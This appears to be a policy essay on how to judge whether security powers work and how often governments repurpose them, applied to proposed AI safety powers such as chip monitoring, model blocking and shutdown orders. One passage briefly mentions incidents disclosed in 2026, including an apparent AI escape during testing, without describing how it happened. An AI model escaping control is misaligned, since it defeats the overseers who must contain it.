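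Anderson's team examined about 60 case studies from the agencies and the intelligence reports behind them. It also read internal documents in which officials discussed how useful the powers were, and questioned about 85 intelligence officials, partly about whether other methods could have achieved the same results. It concluded that the operational case was proven for three of the powers, and "distinct" but not yet proven for bulk hacking. Alternatives sometimes existed, but they were often slower, less effective, more dangerous, more expensive or more intrusive. The team did not judge proportionality, the legal test of whether an interference with rights is suitable, necessary and not excessive, because Anderson's terms of reference left that to Parliament.

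Anderson did not dispute the American verdict on phone records, but argued that it could not simply be applied to the British power to collect communications records. MI5, the domestic security agency, made 20,042 applications to use such data in 2015, while the NSA had searched for about 300 numbers a year. The British agencies could also use the data for more purposes, such as counter-espionage, and kept it for one year instead of five. The difference in use is large enough to matter, but frequent use may show only that officers found the data convenient. The case studies are needed to show that officers got results they could not have got otherwise.

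Liberty (2016), a British civil liberties group that campaigned against the powers, objected that Anderson had tested whether the powers were useful when he should have tested whether they were necessary. Shortly before the review began, a minister had promised in writing that it would address necessity, but the word did not appear in the terms of reference. Anderson said he had avoided the word because in ordinary speech it can include proportionality, which was outside his remit. Liberty answered that usefulness alone can't justify surveillance tools, since many are useful, including cameras everywhere and large DNA databases.

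Liberty's general complaint goes a little too far, because Anderson's team did ask whether other methods would have worked, which is a large part of what most people mean by necessity. Liberty's more specific complaint is harder to dismiss. It had proposed that the agencies filter messages as they passed through a cable and store only those that matched a target, instead of storing a large volume and searching it later. Anderson considered a different kind of targeted interception, which relied on warrants served on communications companies, but according to Liberty he never addressed its main proposal. He also acknowledged that he had seen only a small sample of the agencies' work, and that other methods would certainly be available in some circumstances.

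The timetable made independence difficult. Anderson had two months, and a security clearance can take six, so he had to choose people who already had one. His three advisers included a former technology director of GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency, and a former intelligence director of the National Crime Agency. He had also said a year earlier that he had no doubt about the value of bulk interception, though he insisted he was willing to change his mind. This doesn't show that the findings were wrong, but it gives a sceptic who can't see the files less reason to accept them.

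### What case studies can't show

For the US National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015), a committee had to consider whether technology could replace bulk collection with something more targeted, using case studies where possible. The cases helped it understand how analysts used bulk data, but were not particularly helpful in identifying alternatives. The committee relied on general principles instead, and found that bulk collection in many cases contributes what other methods cannot.

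If investigators learn of a suspect today and want to know whom that person phoned last year, they need records that somebody kept before the suspicion arose. A filter that starts with today's suspect can't recover them. This follows from how the methods work, so establishing it doesn't require a count of past successes. But it doesn't show how often last year's calls matter, or that the government has to keep the records itself. The phone records programme had this advantage, yet the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) could not find a case in which the programme had changed the result.

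The National Research Council also doubted that measures comparing bulk with targeted collection would matter much, because policymakers decide what to collect according to how threatened they feel. That may be right, but it is a poor reason to stop measuring, because a legislature that feels threatened is especially likely to overestimate what a power will do.

### Why the reviewers disagreed

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the powers. Section 702 surveillance targets people whom officials already have a reason to watch, whereas the phone records programme collected nearly everybody's records. PCLOB found it unsurprising that Section 702 produced useful information. British agencies used their powers against cyberattacks, child sexual abuse and organised crime as well as terrorism, which gave the powers more chances to be useful. PCLOB could assess only counterterrorism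 in any depth.

The reviewers also had different standards of success. Anderson asked the agencies to agree on a classification of usefulness and adopted it for his review, which Liberty complained about. PCLOB wrote its own classification. PCLOB also gave little weight to a faster search unless the time saved had changed something, while Anderson counted slowness among the drawbacks of the alternatives. An agency that used bulk data to save a week on an investigation with no deadline would do better under Anderson's approach.

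In both countries the agencies chose the cases, presumably from among their best. A programme that does badly on examples its defenders picked is probably weak, so the finding against the phone records programme is fairly secure. Doing well on such examples is weaker evidence that a programme works, so it helps that Anderson also used internal documents, which showed what officials had written to each other about the powers.

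Requiring a unique contribution can also lead reviewers to reject a useful power. If two smoke alarms in the same hallway would both have detected every fire so far, each looks worthless while the other is there, but removing both would be a mistake. Similarly, if a reviewer assesses each of five overlapping powers on the assumption that the other four remain, all five might fail the test. PCLOB avoided this mistake with the phone records by recommending that one programme end while the subpoenas and other tools that did the same work remained. A legislature considering several AI safety powers together should compare whole packages.

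### Reviewing an AI safety power

A review of an AI safety power would need access to companies' files as well as the government's, since developers hold much of the evidence about what their models can do. Many of the people qualified to assess that evidence will have worked for a developer or an intelligence agency. A government that wants outsiders on the panel would have to start processing their security clearances well before the vote, which the British government did not do. The review's questions would also depend on which power it was examining.

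| Question | Blocking a model | Monitoring chips |
|---|---|---|
| What would count as a success? | Testers confirm that the blocked model could do what officials feared | Monitoring reveals a dangerous training run that nobody had declared |
| What else might have worked? | A limited release, better filters, or the developer's own decision to wait | Company reports, export records, informants, or a demand for one data centre's logs |
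| What could make the power look better than it is? | People can get a similar model elsewhere | Officials already knew about the run |
| What could a reassuring result miss? | Abilities that the tests failed to bring out | Chips outside the scheme |

Chip monitoring resembles the phone records programme, because officials would collect information about many lawful users in the hope of finding a few dangerous ones. Reviewers could use PCLOB's method with little change, asking of each lead whether officials already had the information and whether a request to one company would have produced it. They should also be as careful as the President's Review Group about negative results. A registry with no undeclared training runs would not show whether chips had been smuggled.

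A blocking power is different because the order itself stops the release. Evaluators still have to work out what would have happened if the release had gone ahead. That is easier than in counterterrorism, where investigators can't rerun a disrupted plot. A blocked model still exists, so testers can find out in a sealed environment whether it helps people to make a weapon. They can also try the same tasks with models that are already available. If those do equally well, the block achieved little. But testers can't find out this way whether anyone would have used the model to do harm.

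The order that cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026 would be a good first case to review. Reviewers with clearance could read the unpublished order, examine the evidence behind it and ask whether a narrower measure would have been enough. They could also check what happened once access returned. If no harm followed, that would be some evidence that the danger was smaller than officials thought, unless Anthropic had improved its safeguards in the meantime.

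Reviewers could also ask which powers would have prevented the incidents disclosed in the summer of 2026, much as PCLOB did with the September 11 attacks. The Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's four cases all happened during tests, so a power to block public release would probably have made no difference. A report that OpenAI was using many chips would hardly have attracted attention. A shutdown order might have limited the damage, but only if somebody had noticed the escape in time. Legislators who cite these incidents to support a licensing or blocking scheme are using evidence that fits a different power.

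### When there are almost no successes to count

There were plenty of chances to see whether the phone records programme worked. PCLOB noted that the programme gave no advance warning of the subway plot, the attempt to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 or the attempted car bombing in Times Square. An AI catastrophe is expected to be rare, so a power meant to prevent one may go decades without a similar test.

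Those decades would provide little evidence. In the earlier invented example, the power cuts the ten-year chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 4%, so a decade without one has a 96% chance if the power works as assumed and a 95% chance if it does nothing. Someone who began such a decade thinking the two equally likely would end it about 50.3% confident that the power works. That change is too small for officials to reasonably claim success, or for critics to treat the lack of foiled catastrophes as a failure.

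This makes Brand's argument stronger for AI than it was for phone records. Defenders of the NSA's programme had compared it to fire insurance, worth having even if the house never burns down. Medine answered in The Washington Times (2014) that the mere possibility that the programme would be useful in future did not justify such an intrusion. That was a reasonable answer about a programme that had run for years, with real plots to detect, and had produced few results. It is less convincing for a power meant to prevent something that has never happened. But the insurance argument can't be enough by itself, because it would support any power, including a useless one.

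Reviewers can instead break the operational case into steps and test those they can. Suppose half the danger comes from training runs on chips that a monitoring scheme covers, the monitors would notice 60% of those runs, and officials would stop two-thirds of the noticed runs in time. Multiplying the three figures gives an r of 20%, not counting anyone the monitoring deters. To test the second figure, a team could secretly start undeclared runs at several data centres, with the owners' consent, and record how many the monitors caught. Exercises could show how quickly officials act on a warning. Real adversaries would probably hide better than the test team, so these results are likely to be optimistic. If the monitors caught only 6% of the practice runs, r would fall to 2%, and Congress could learn that before a catastrophe.

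The first figure, the share of the danger that involves chips covered by the scheme, is much harder to test because it depends on how dangerous systems will be built and by whom. Reviewers can examine the reasoning behind it and ask forecasters who disagree for their own numbers, but access to secret files would not settle the question.

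## How often are security powers turned to other uses?

A team can test whether monitors notice an undeclared training run by staging one, but no similar test can show whether a government would be tempted to misuse the monitoring. An estimate of q, the added chance of serious abuse, therefore has to start from what governments did with earlier powers. Ideally it would use a base rate, meaning how often abuse occurred in comparable past cases, but the evidence for one is patchy. Good counts exist for one type of American search warrant and for states of emergency, and journalists and historians have documented some single cases well. These sources measure different things, so adding them together would produce a number with no clear meaning.

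### What counts as a change of purpose

Hundreds of publications a year use the term "function creep", but Koops (2021) noted in *The concept of function creep* that nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. Koops defined it as an "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore "contestable" change in a data-processing system's "proper activity".

Most of those words matter for counting cases. A system's "proper activity" is what it is supposed to do, so anyone counting needs a record of what that was before the change. "Transformative" rules out mere growth, such as an agency running twice as many searches for the same purpose. "Imperceptibly" means that each step looks like more of the same, although the result is a change in kind. "Contestable" means that people can dispute whether the change was acceptable. The term "function creep" is pejorative, so anyone who uses it is already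 taking a side in that dispute.

Koops's definition is narrower than the range of repurposing that would worry a legislator. It covers only data-processing systems, so it fits a registry of AI chips but not an order to shut down a model. It also seems to exclude new purposes that a legislature openly votes to add, since everyone can see the change.

According to an essay from the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, Koops and others are wrong to treat function creep as an exception. It is how algorithmic systems normally operate, on this view, because people can easily extend them to new functions. If that is right, counting every new use as function creep would show it in nearly 100% of databases, and that figure wouldn't help distinguish dangerous databases from harmless ones.

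A workable counting rule therefore has to be stricter. Before looking at how officials used a power, the person counting should write down both the purpose given in the text of the law and the purpose its sponsors gave the legislature. A use outside the sponsors' stated purpose counts as repurposing, and a separate column records whether it also fell outside the text. Two people should classify each case independently and publish how often they disagreed. Neither an agency nor its critics should do this alone, because the agency will describe its purpose broadly and the critics will describe it narrowly.

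The rule also has to specify what to count. Suppose a country has 20 security powers, and officials use each one 1,000 times a year for ten years. They misuse four of the powers 50 times each, with each power's misuse confined to a single year. Misuse then affects 20% of the powers, 2% of the years in which a power was in force (counting each power's years separately), and 0.1% of all uses. The agency could accurately quote the last figure, and its critics the first. The inequality compares risks over a fixed period such as ten years, so q should be the share of powers misused within that period, here 20%.

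### Secret searches and the war on drugs

American police who search a house normally have to announce themselves and leave a copy of the warrant. Section 213 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed weeks after the September 11 attacks, authorised judges to let federal officers search a place secretly and tell the owner later. Officers must now tell the owner within 30 days, unless a judge allows more time.

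Terrorism accounts for very few delayed-notice search warrants. Federal courts received 19,478 requests for them in fiscal 2020, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2020*. The Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act at 20* (2021) found that officials used them in fewer than 250 terrorism investigations that year. If each investigation involved one warrant, terrorism accounted for under 1.3% of requests. The office's *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023* put drug offences at 72% of 16,987 requests, fraud at 6% and weapons at 5%. Terrorism was not in the top three, so its share was at most 5%. Techdirt's *FBI's Use Of 'Sneak And Peek' Warrants Still Steadily Increasing* quotes similarly low figures for earlier years, with 37 terrorism requests out of 3,970 in 2010 and 51 out of 11,129 in 2013.

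The EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group) thought such numbers vindicated the people who had urged Congress to drop Section 213, because its supporters had said they needed it against terrorism. But the statute always allowed these warrants for evidence of any federal crime. The Congressional Research Service recounts that two federal appeals courts had also ruled on secret searches before the Act, both in methamphetamine cases. Congress was partly giving an existing practice, including its use against drugs, a firmer legal basis.

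The rate of repurposing in these records therefore depends on how the provision's purpose is defined. The rate is close to zero judged by the text of the law, but about 99% if the purpose was fighting terrorism. Robert Mueller, then director of the FBI, told Congress in 2005 that the provision was invaluable in the war on terror and against "serious criminal conduct". Most drug cases would be proper uses on that description, though the Justice Department had also admitted to a secret search in a case about fraudulent checks, which is harder to fit. Supporters probably won backing for a general police power by pointing to a frightening special case. That is a good reason for legislators to read the text of an AI bill instead of trusting the examples in speeches. It is weaker evidence that officials ignore the limits legislators set, since there was no such limit in this case.

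The growth in the numbers is also hard to interpret. Judges reported 174 delayed-notice warrants in 2006 and 5,601 in 2012. A post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, *Why the EFF -- and then others -- probably misunderstood the numbers*, pointed out that the reports probably mix secret searches of homes with warrants for emails, phone locations and GPS trackers. Before the Patriot Act, the FBI routinely got emails with a subpoena and put trackers on cars with no judicial oversight. Courts and investigators later moved to warrants for both, and officials often delay telling the target. Part of the rise may therefore reflect stronger privacy protection. Jonathan Witmer-Rich's *The Rapid Rise of Delayed Notice Searches* (2014) examined the same warrants and concluded that the data could not separate this explanation from an increase in secret searches. Congress had required the annual reports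 to learn how often officers secretly entered homes and businesses, but it still could not tell from them.

A legislature that wants to detect repurposing of an AI safety power should specify the reporting categories in advance. For chip monitoring, an annual report could list the stated reason for each request, what type of information officials obtained and which agency eventually used it. The total number of requests alone would not be enough to identify abuse, because it would rise if officials abused the scheme but also if more companies bought chips.

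### States of emergency

There is more and better international evidence on emergency powers. Nine out of ten constitutions have emergency provisions, and at least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2019, according to *State of Emergency*, a book by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt. Because so many governments have used these powers, researchers can compare emergencies in which governments misused them with those in which they didn't.

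In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (2022), Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali classified 115 of 853 emergency declarations, or 13%, as unlawful. A government could break the constitution by declaring an emergency improperly, exceeding its powers during the emergency, or keeping it going past the legal limit. Breaches were more common in autocracies than in democracies, and more likely when an emergency followed political turmoil than when it followed a natural disaster.

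The 13% is a rate per declaration, and countries declare emergencies repeatedly. If a country declared five, each with an independent 13.5% chance of being unlawful, the chance of at least one breach would be about 52%. The true figure would be lower because the chances aren't independent: a government that has broken the rules once is presumably more likely to do so again. Unlawfulness is also an imperfect measure of repurposing. It includes cases where a government extends flood relief a week too long, but misses those where a government uses lawful powers to harass the opposition.

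*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This is a relative increase, so it does not mean that most emergencies damage democracy. If democracies had a 4% chance of eroding in an ordinary year, for example, the chance in an emergency year would be 7%.

*When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), an earlier version of the work, put the increase at 59% for the same number of countries and the same period. The estimate evidently depends a good deal on how the researchers set up the analysis. In their Good Authority article, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy*, they explain that the 59% already accounts for other influences, such as economic development and inequality.

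Some of the decline that follows an emergency declaration might also have happened without it. A president who already plans to weaken the courts may declare an emergency as a step in the plan, or a violent crisis may cause both the emergency and the decline. Controlling for a country's wealth does not remove either problem. If half of the hypothetical three-point increase would have happened without the declaration, q should include only 1.5 points.

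A government can provoke riots, and its policies can affect terrorism, but it doesn't cause hurricanes, so *State of Emergency* analyses natural disasters separately from terrorism and political turmoil. After disasters, basic human rights tended to suffer more where governments could easily declare an emergency. This is better evidence that the powers themselves do harm, but it isn't proof, because countries with loose emergency rules may differ in other ways. The book gives the example of Rafael Trujillo, who became president of the Dominican Republic in 1930. When a hurricane struck soon afterwards, he used it as a pretext to seize bank accounts and impose martial law, though he might have found another pretext without it. These measures helped to establish a dictatorship that lasted decades.

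In early May 2020, during the pandemic, 99 countries were in a constitutional state of emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that, surprisingly, unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies this time, and that better rule of law was associated with a higher risk. Breaches may be easier to detect where courts and journalists are free to look for them, or democracies with no recent experience of such emergencies may have improvised badly. Either way, a legislature shouldn't assume that a good general reputation for legality protects it in a new kind of crisis, such as an AI emergency.

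Like shutdown orders, emergency decrees are public and concentrate authority in the executive, and officials justify them by the need for speed. But an emergency declaration can suspend rights across a whole society, whereas the US Kill Switch bill would apply to AI models and the companies that run them. A shutdown order should usually affect democracy less, unless AI systems have become so important that shutting them down would silence the press or stop a political rival's campaign.

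### Weapons inspectors in Iraq

International verification of AI would put inspectors or monitoring devices inside a rival country's data centres. The closest precedent is the United Nations Special Commission, which the Security Council created after the 1991 Gulf War to make sure Iraq gave up its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles.

The commission had no intelligence service, so it borrowed experts, equipment and information from governments and depended heavily on the United States. Iraq hid documents and moved equipment ahead of inspections. In the mid-1990s the inspectors began to intercept Iraqi communications to find out how the concealment worked. This was arguably still part of the search for weapons.

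Barton Gellman reported in The Washington Post in March 1999 that US intelligence agencies had spent about three years using the commission's cover to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without the commission's knowledge. They had hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from the commission's remote cameras. Much of what they heard had little to do with banned weapons but was valuable for planning air strikes. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998.

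This clearly counts as repurposing under the rule above. The Security Council had stated the purpose in writing, the eavesdropping served a different one, and the body in charge had not agreed to it. A government that supplied the technology could add a second function to it even if the inspectors were honest, because they lacked the means to notice.

The inspections were misused, but they also worked, at least in part. The commission supervised the destruction of large stocks of chemical weapons. In 1995, after inspectors traced unexplained imports of material for growing bacteria, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme.

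Misuse can also make a power less effective, which lowers r. The inspectors left just before the bombing, and UN weapons inspectors did not return until November 2002. Iraq had been obstructing inspections for years and had stopped cooperating before the newspapers published the story, so the spying was not the only cause. But Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports made the accusation much harder to dismiss. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced the commission with a body that employed its own inspectors instead of borrowing them from governments.

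Much of this would also apply to an AI agreement. The people best able to inspect a data centre may work for intelligence agencies or competing companies, and a device that reports how a chip is used could contain a function the host doesn't know about. The host would also have secrets worth stealing, such as a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up). Iraq was unusual in being a defeated country whose government the United States openly wanted to remove, which gave American agencies an exceptionally strong motive. Two powers that inspected each other could retaliate. One case also can't show how often inspections are misused. Estimating that would require examining the routine visits of other inspectorates too, including the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons.

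### The powers nobody writes about

People study the Iraq inspections because something went wrong. Likewise, critics of security powers cite the British councils that used covert surveillance against petty offences. Hardly anybody writes about a power that officials used for ten years as intended.

Selective coverage can badly distort a base rate. Suppose a country has 100 security powers and officials repurpose ten of them. Journalists and scholars write about nine of those ten, but only 21 of the other 90. Someone who collects everything in the literature will find 30 powers, nine of them repurposed, and conclude that the rate is 30% when it is 10%.

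Secrecy biases the count in the opposite direction, because officials may repurpose a power without anyone outside learning of it. Even the agency's own records are sometimes incomplete. The FBI failed to track some of its searches for Americans' data under Section 702 in 2024 and 2025, according to Just Security's *Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*. If ten more of the 100 powers had been repurposed in secret, the real rate would be 20%, and the rate in the published literature would still be too high, though by less.

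A count that ends five years after a law passes will miss any new uses that begin in year 20. Yousef (2026), in *How the Trump administration is using a post-9/11 counterterrorism tool at home*, reported growing evidence that counterterrorism methods were increasingly being used domestically, 25 years after the 9/11 attacks. The US testing scheme for AI models is far too new for its record to be reassuring about the long run.

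Powers that legislatures refused leave no record of misuse either, and they may have been the most dangerous. If lawmakers are good at spotting bad proposals, the record of enacted powers will understate the risk of a typical new proposal.

Researchers can remove some of these biases by starting from a list of powers instead of a list of scandals. For example, they could trace how officials used every section of a large statute such as the Patriot Act. The study of 853 emergency declarations does something similar, because it includes those where nothing improper happened. Its 13% figure is therefore more informative than a much longer list of notorious cases, even though it measures breaches of the constitution and not changes of purpose.

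### Which past cases are comparable

Even with a perfect count, an analyst must still choose a reference class, the set of past cases to treat as comparable. Suppose a legislature is considering a licence for large clusters of AI chips and wants to know the chance that officials will repurpose it. In this invented example, officials repurposed three of ten surveillance powers within ten years, but only one of 20 technical licensing powers, such as those over medicines or aircraft parts.

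Laplace's rule turns a short record into a forecast. If an event happened in s of n past cases, its estimated chance in the next case is (s + 1) / (n + 2). This adds one imaginary case where the event happened and one where it didn't, so a short record with no abuses doesn't produce a forecast of zero. The forecast is 4/12, or 33%, for surveillance powers and 2/22, or 9%, for technical licensing. If the analyst puts all 30 powers in one class, it is 5/32, or 16%.

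All three calculations concern the same proposal, so a critic who classes it as surveillance and an advocate who classes it as licensing can get very different answers while agreeing on the facts. Choosing the most specific class available doesn't solve this problem, because "laws that license clusters of AI chips" may have no past cases. Laplace's rule would then give 50%, which reflects only a lack of evidence.

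Small samples also leave a wide margin of error. The rule assumes that the analyst thought every possible rate equally likely before seeing any cases. On that assumption, the true rate has a 95% chance of being between about 11% and 61% for surveillance powers, and between about 1% and 24% for licensing powers. These ranges overlap, and thirty cases would suggest, but not settle, that surveillance powers are turned to other uses more often.

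An analyst should choose the class of comparison cases by the features that make repurposing more or less likely, and should pick those features before seeing which answer they favour. The emergency studies support two features, political usefulness and breadth of wording. Governments broke the rules more often after political turmoil than after natural disasters, and *State of Emergency* reports that conditions took longer to return to normal where the executive stood to gain more power. On wording, Bjørnskov and colleagues studied 97 emergencies declared in response to domestic events and found more unlawful ones where the constitution allowed emergencies on more grounds. During the pandemic, more permissive provisions were also associated with more unlawful behaviour.

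The evidence on secrecy and choice of target comes more from cases than from statistics. The Iraq case suggests that officials can more easily add a hidden purpose to a power that already operates in secret. A target who knows about an order and can afford lawyers will probably fight it. Officers carry out delayed-notice searches fairly often, but the Congressional Research Service notes that people have rarely challenged them in court. A large AI company that loses access to its own product is better able to bring a challenge than most people subject to those searches.

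These features put the AI safety powers in different classes, even when one bill contains several of them.

| Power | What officials could gain by misusing it | Who would notice | Closest past cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Trade secrets and early warning of bad news | The company, perhaps years later | Accident reporting in aviation |
| Testing before release | Early use of new capabilities, and influence over the company | The company, which may prefer to keep quiet | Product licensing, or intelligence gathering if a spy agency runs the tests |
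| Chip monitoring | Knowledge of who is computing, where and how much | Possibly nobody | Phone records programmes and the Iraq inspections |
| Blocking a model | A means to punish or reward a company | The company and its customers | Export controls and medicine licensing |
| Emergency shutdown | The ability to silence a rival's or critic's systems | Everyone who uses the system | States of emergency |

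Testing is the hardest power to classify, because the same law could belong in either class depending on who carries it out. If a civilian laboratory checks models against a published list of dangers, medicine licensing is a reasonable comparison. But the National Security Agency defines which models the current American scheme covers, and since its main job is to collect foreign intelligence, it has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking.

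For blocking powers, the estimated rate of misuse depends mostly on the wording. Anthropic's proposed standard, a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", would give officials less discretion than a general reference to national security. But the estimate should be higher where a power is politically useful. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that a government can want leverage over an AI company for reasons that have little to do with preventing a catastrophe. Comparisons with medicine licensing may therefore understate the risk, because few governments care as much about controlling a company that makes blood-pressure pills.

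When a power fits two classes, the analyst can take a weighted average of their rates. Someone who thinks a chip scheme resembles surveillance twice as much as it resembles licensing would give the invented surveillance rate twice the weight of the licensing rate and get about 25%. The weights are a matter of judgment, but readers can see them and substitute their own.

### Common misuse and serious misuse

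To calculate q from a rate of repurposing, an analyst has to estimate how often repurposing does serious harm, then subtract the abuse that would have happened without the power.

In the invented example of the two risks, the fully corrected benefit of the power was 0.32 and a serious abuse would cause a loss of 20. Suppose one repurposing in ten is serious and none of that abuse would have happened without the power. Whether the legislature should grant the power then depends on the choice of reference class alone. The surveillance rate of 33% gives a 3.3% chance of serious abuse and an expected loss of 0.67, which exceeds the benefit, so the legislature should refuse the power. The licensing rate of 9% gives an expected loss of 0.18, so it should grant the power.

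But one in ten is unlikely to be right for every power. The delayed-notice warrants show that a secondary use can be frequent without threatening the political system. Secretly searching a drug suspect's home is a real intrusion, but a judge has approved the search and the suspect eventually learns of it. Emergency powers can be misused less often and do much more damage. After the failed coup of July 2016, the Turkish president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, declared a state of emergency under which the government detained thousands of people without trial and dismissed more than 100,000 public employees. He also used the period to change the constitution to give the presidency more power.

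A power that officials misuse more often can easily have the lower expected loss. If they are certain to repurpose a reporting scheme but this does only 0.1 units of harm, the expected loss is 0.1. A shutdown power with a 1% chance of an abuse that does 100 units of harm has an expected loss of 1.0, ten times as much.

Counts of past repurposing would therefore be more useful if they recorded how many people each case harmed, how badly, and how long it took to stop. A table that records only whether officials used a power for a new purpose would give the secret search of a home nursing business in a health fraud case, which the Justice Department admitted to in 2003, the same weight as the American eavesdropping in Iraq.

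## What can the record of the body receiving the power show?

A base rate of misuse is an average across many powers and the bodies that held them. A legislature gives a power to one particular body, and if that body has a record, the record can justify raising or lowering the estimate of misuse. The size of the adjustment depends on whether the same sort of people still run the body, whether the new power offers them similar temptations, and whether anyone would have noticed earlier abuse.

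The FBI's spying on civil rights leaders in the 1960s is better evidence about the bureau under J. Edgar Hoover, who led it for 48 years, than about today's FBI, whose directors normally serve no more than ten years. Some habits outlast a leader, though, because staff pass them on. Incentives can matter more than habits. An agency that has handled aircraft accident reports honestly for decades had little to gain by distorting them, so its record is weak evidence of what it would do with a power to shut down the AI model of a company the president had publicly attacked.

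A clean record also means little if abuse would have stayed hidden. Suppose a legislator thinks an agency is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that a careful agency has a 10% chance of committing a serious abuse within ten years, while a careless one has an 80% chance. Ten years pass and no abuse comes to light. If outsiders had a 90% chance of discovering a serious abuse, the probability that the agency is careless falls from 50% to 24%. If they had only a 10% chance, it falls to 48%.

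### An audit of 293 letters

The FBI uses national security letters to demand phone, bank and other records without a court order. Its use of them is one of the few cases where outsiders can compare an agency's own account of its conduct with an independent check. Before 2001, only a few senior officials could sign the letters, and the records had to concern a foreign power or its agent. The Patriot Act let the heads of all 56 field offices sign them and required only that the records be relevant to a terrorism or espionage investigation. Requests rose from about 8,500 in 2000 to about 56,000 in 2004.

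Congress later ordered the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the inspector general, to look for improper use. *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Use of National Security* (Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, 2007) reports the findings, which the inspector general, Glenn Fine, summarised for Congress in *The FBI’s Use of National Security Letters and Section 215 Requests* (Fine, 2007). Auditors visited four of the eight field offices that made the most requests and read 77 investigation files containing 293 letters. In 17 of the files (22%), they found a total of 22 possible violations that nobody had reported. They also found that 60% of the files broke the FBI's internal rules, for example because nothing showed that a supervisor had reviewed the letter.

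From 2003 to 2005, the entire FBI reported 26 possible violations in more than 143,000 requests, or about 0.02%. The auditors found 7.5 unreported violations per hundred letters. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because one letter can contain many requests. But even if the FBI had sent only 10,000 letters in those three years, the auditors' rate would imply about 750 unreported violations, and the FBI would have reported roughly one violation in thirty.

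The auditors chose the files by judgement, not at random. With a random sample of that size, the true share of affected files would probably be between 14% and 33%, but this selection could have added further error in either direction. The four offices were heavy users, so their agents may have been more practised than others, or more rushed, though Fine saw no reason to think them unusual. The FBI's *Response to DOJ Inspector General's Report* (2007) called the review fair and objective, which makes it harder to dismiss as hostile.

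The audit found mostly carelessness and little repurposing. About 73% of requests served counterterrorism investigations and 26% counterintelligence, which is what the letters were for. Fine found no deliberate violations in the files, and in most cases the FBI could have obtained the same records properly. One of the most troubling findings was that the FBI had sent three phone companies more than 700 "exigent letters", citing urgent circumstances and stating that subpoenas were on their way. Some of the cases were not emergencies, and the FBI had not asked for the subpoenas.

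Function creep could still have happened later, where the auditors couldn't see it. The FBI did not label information in its databases as coming from a national security letter, so nobody could count how often that information reached other agencies or was used in criminal cases. The FBI's tracking database also undercounted the letters themselves, as the files contained 17% more than it recorded.

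For a follow-up review published in 2008, the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General re-examined files that the FBI had already checked itself. Writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Grossman and Stimson (2008), in *National Security Letters*, considered 84 possible violations in about 50,000 requests a strong result. That is nine times the rate per request that the FBI had reported for the earlier years. The increase would be good news if it meant that agents had begun to notice and report their mistakes, and the way to find out is to have someone else reread the files.

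If Congress gave the FBI a power to demand records about AI chips, this audit would be good evidence that the FBI would make many demands, keep poor paperwork and leave many errors unreported, especially in the first years, but weak evidence that agents would target the president's opponents.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

Nobody has done a similar audit of a body that might receive an AI safety power. The most detailed evidence of how the US government treats an AI company that resists it comes from a lawsuit, and the fullest account of the facts is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

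American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had vetted the company for 18 months and given it a top-secret clearance, and in July 2025 it made an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to drop them. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

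Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. In early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, passed in 2010 and 2018. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes the move as unprecedented.

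So the department's earlier record would have been a poor guide. Someone who checked it in December 2025 would have found the department satisfied with the company. What the leadership wanted from the company changed, even though the secretary who signed the designation was already in office when the Pentagon awarded the $200 million agreement.

### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down the designation made under the 2010 law, along with the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the 2018 law (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Circuit, 2026). The two laws define the risk differently. The 2010 law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. The 2018 law also lists sabotage,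 but it covers any person who may "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny its use.

The judges also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The private negotiations had been respectful, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. The four-page memo justifying the designation cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government's other conduct didn't fit a real fear of sabotage either. Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national security, and a senior official told Anthropic the day after the formal designation that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

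According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals court agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but concluded that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term. Lin had considered and rejected that explanation, partly because the restrictions had been in force for two years without anybody calling them a security risk. Lin's reasoning about motive seems stronger, at least for the February announcements, because the officials' own words support it.

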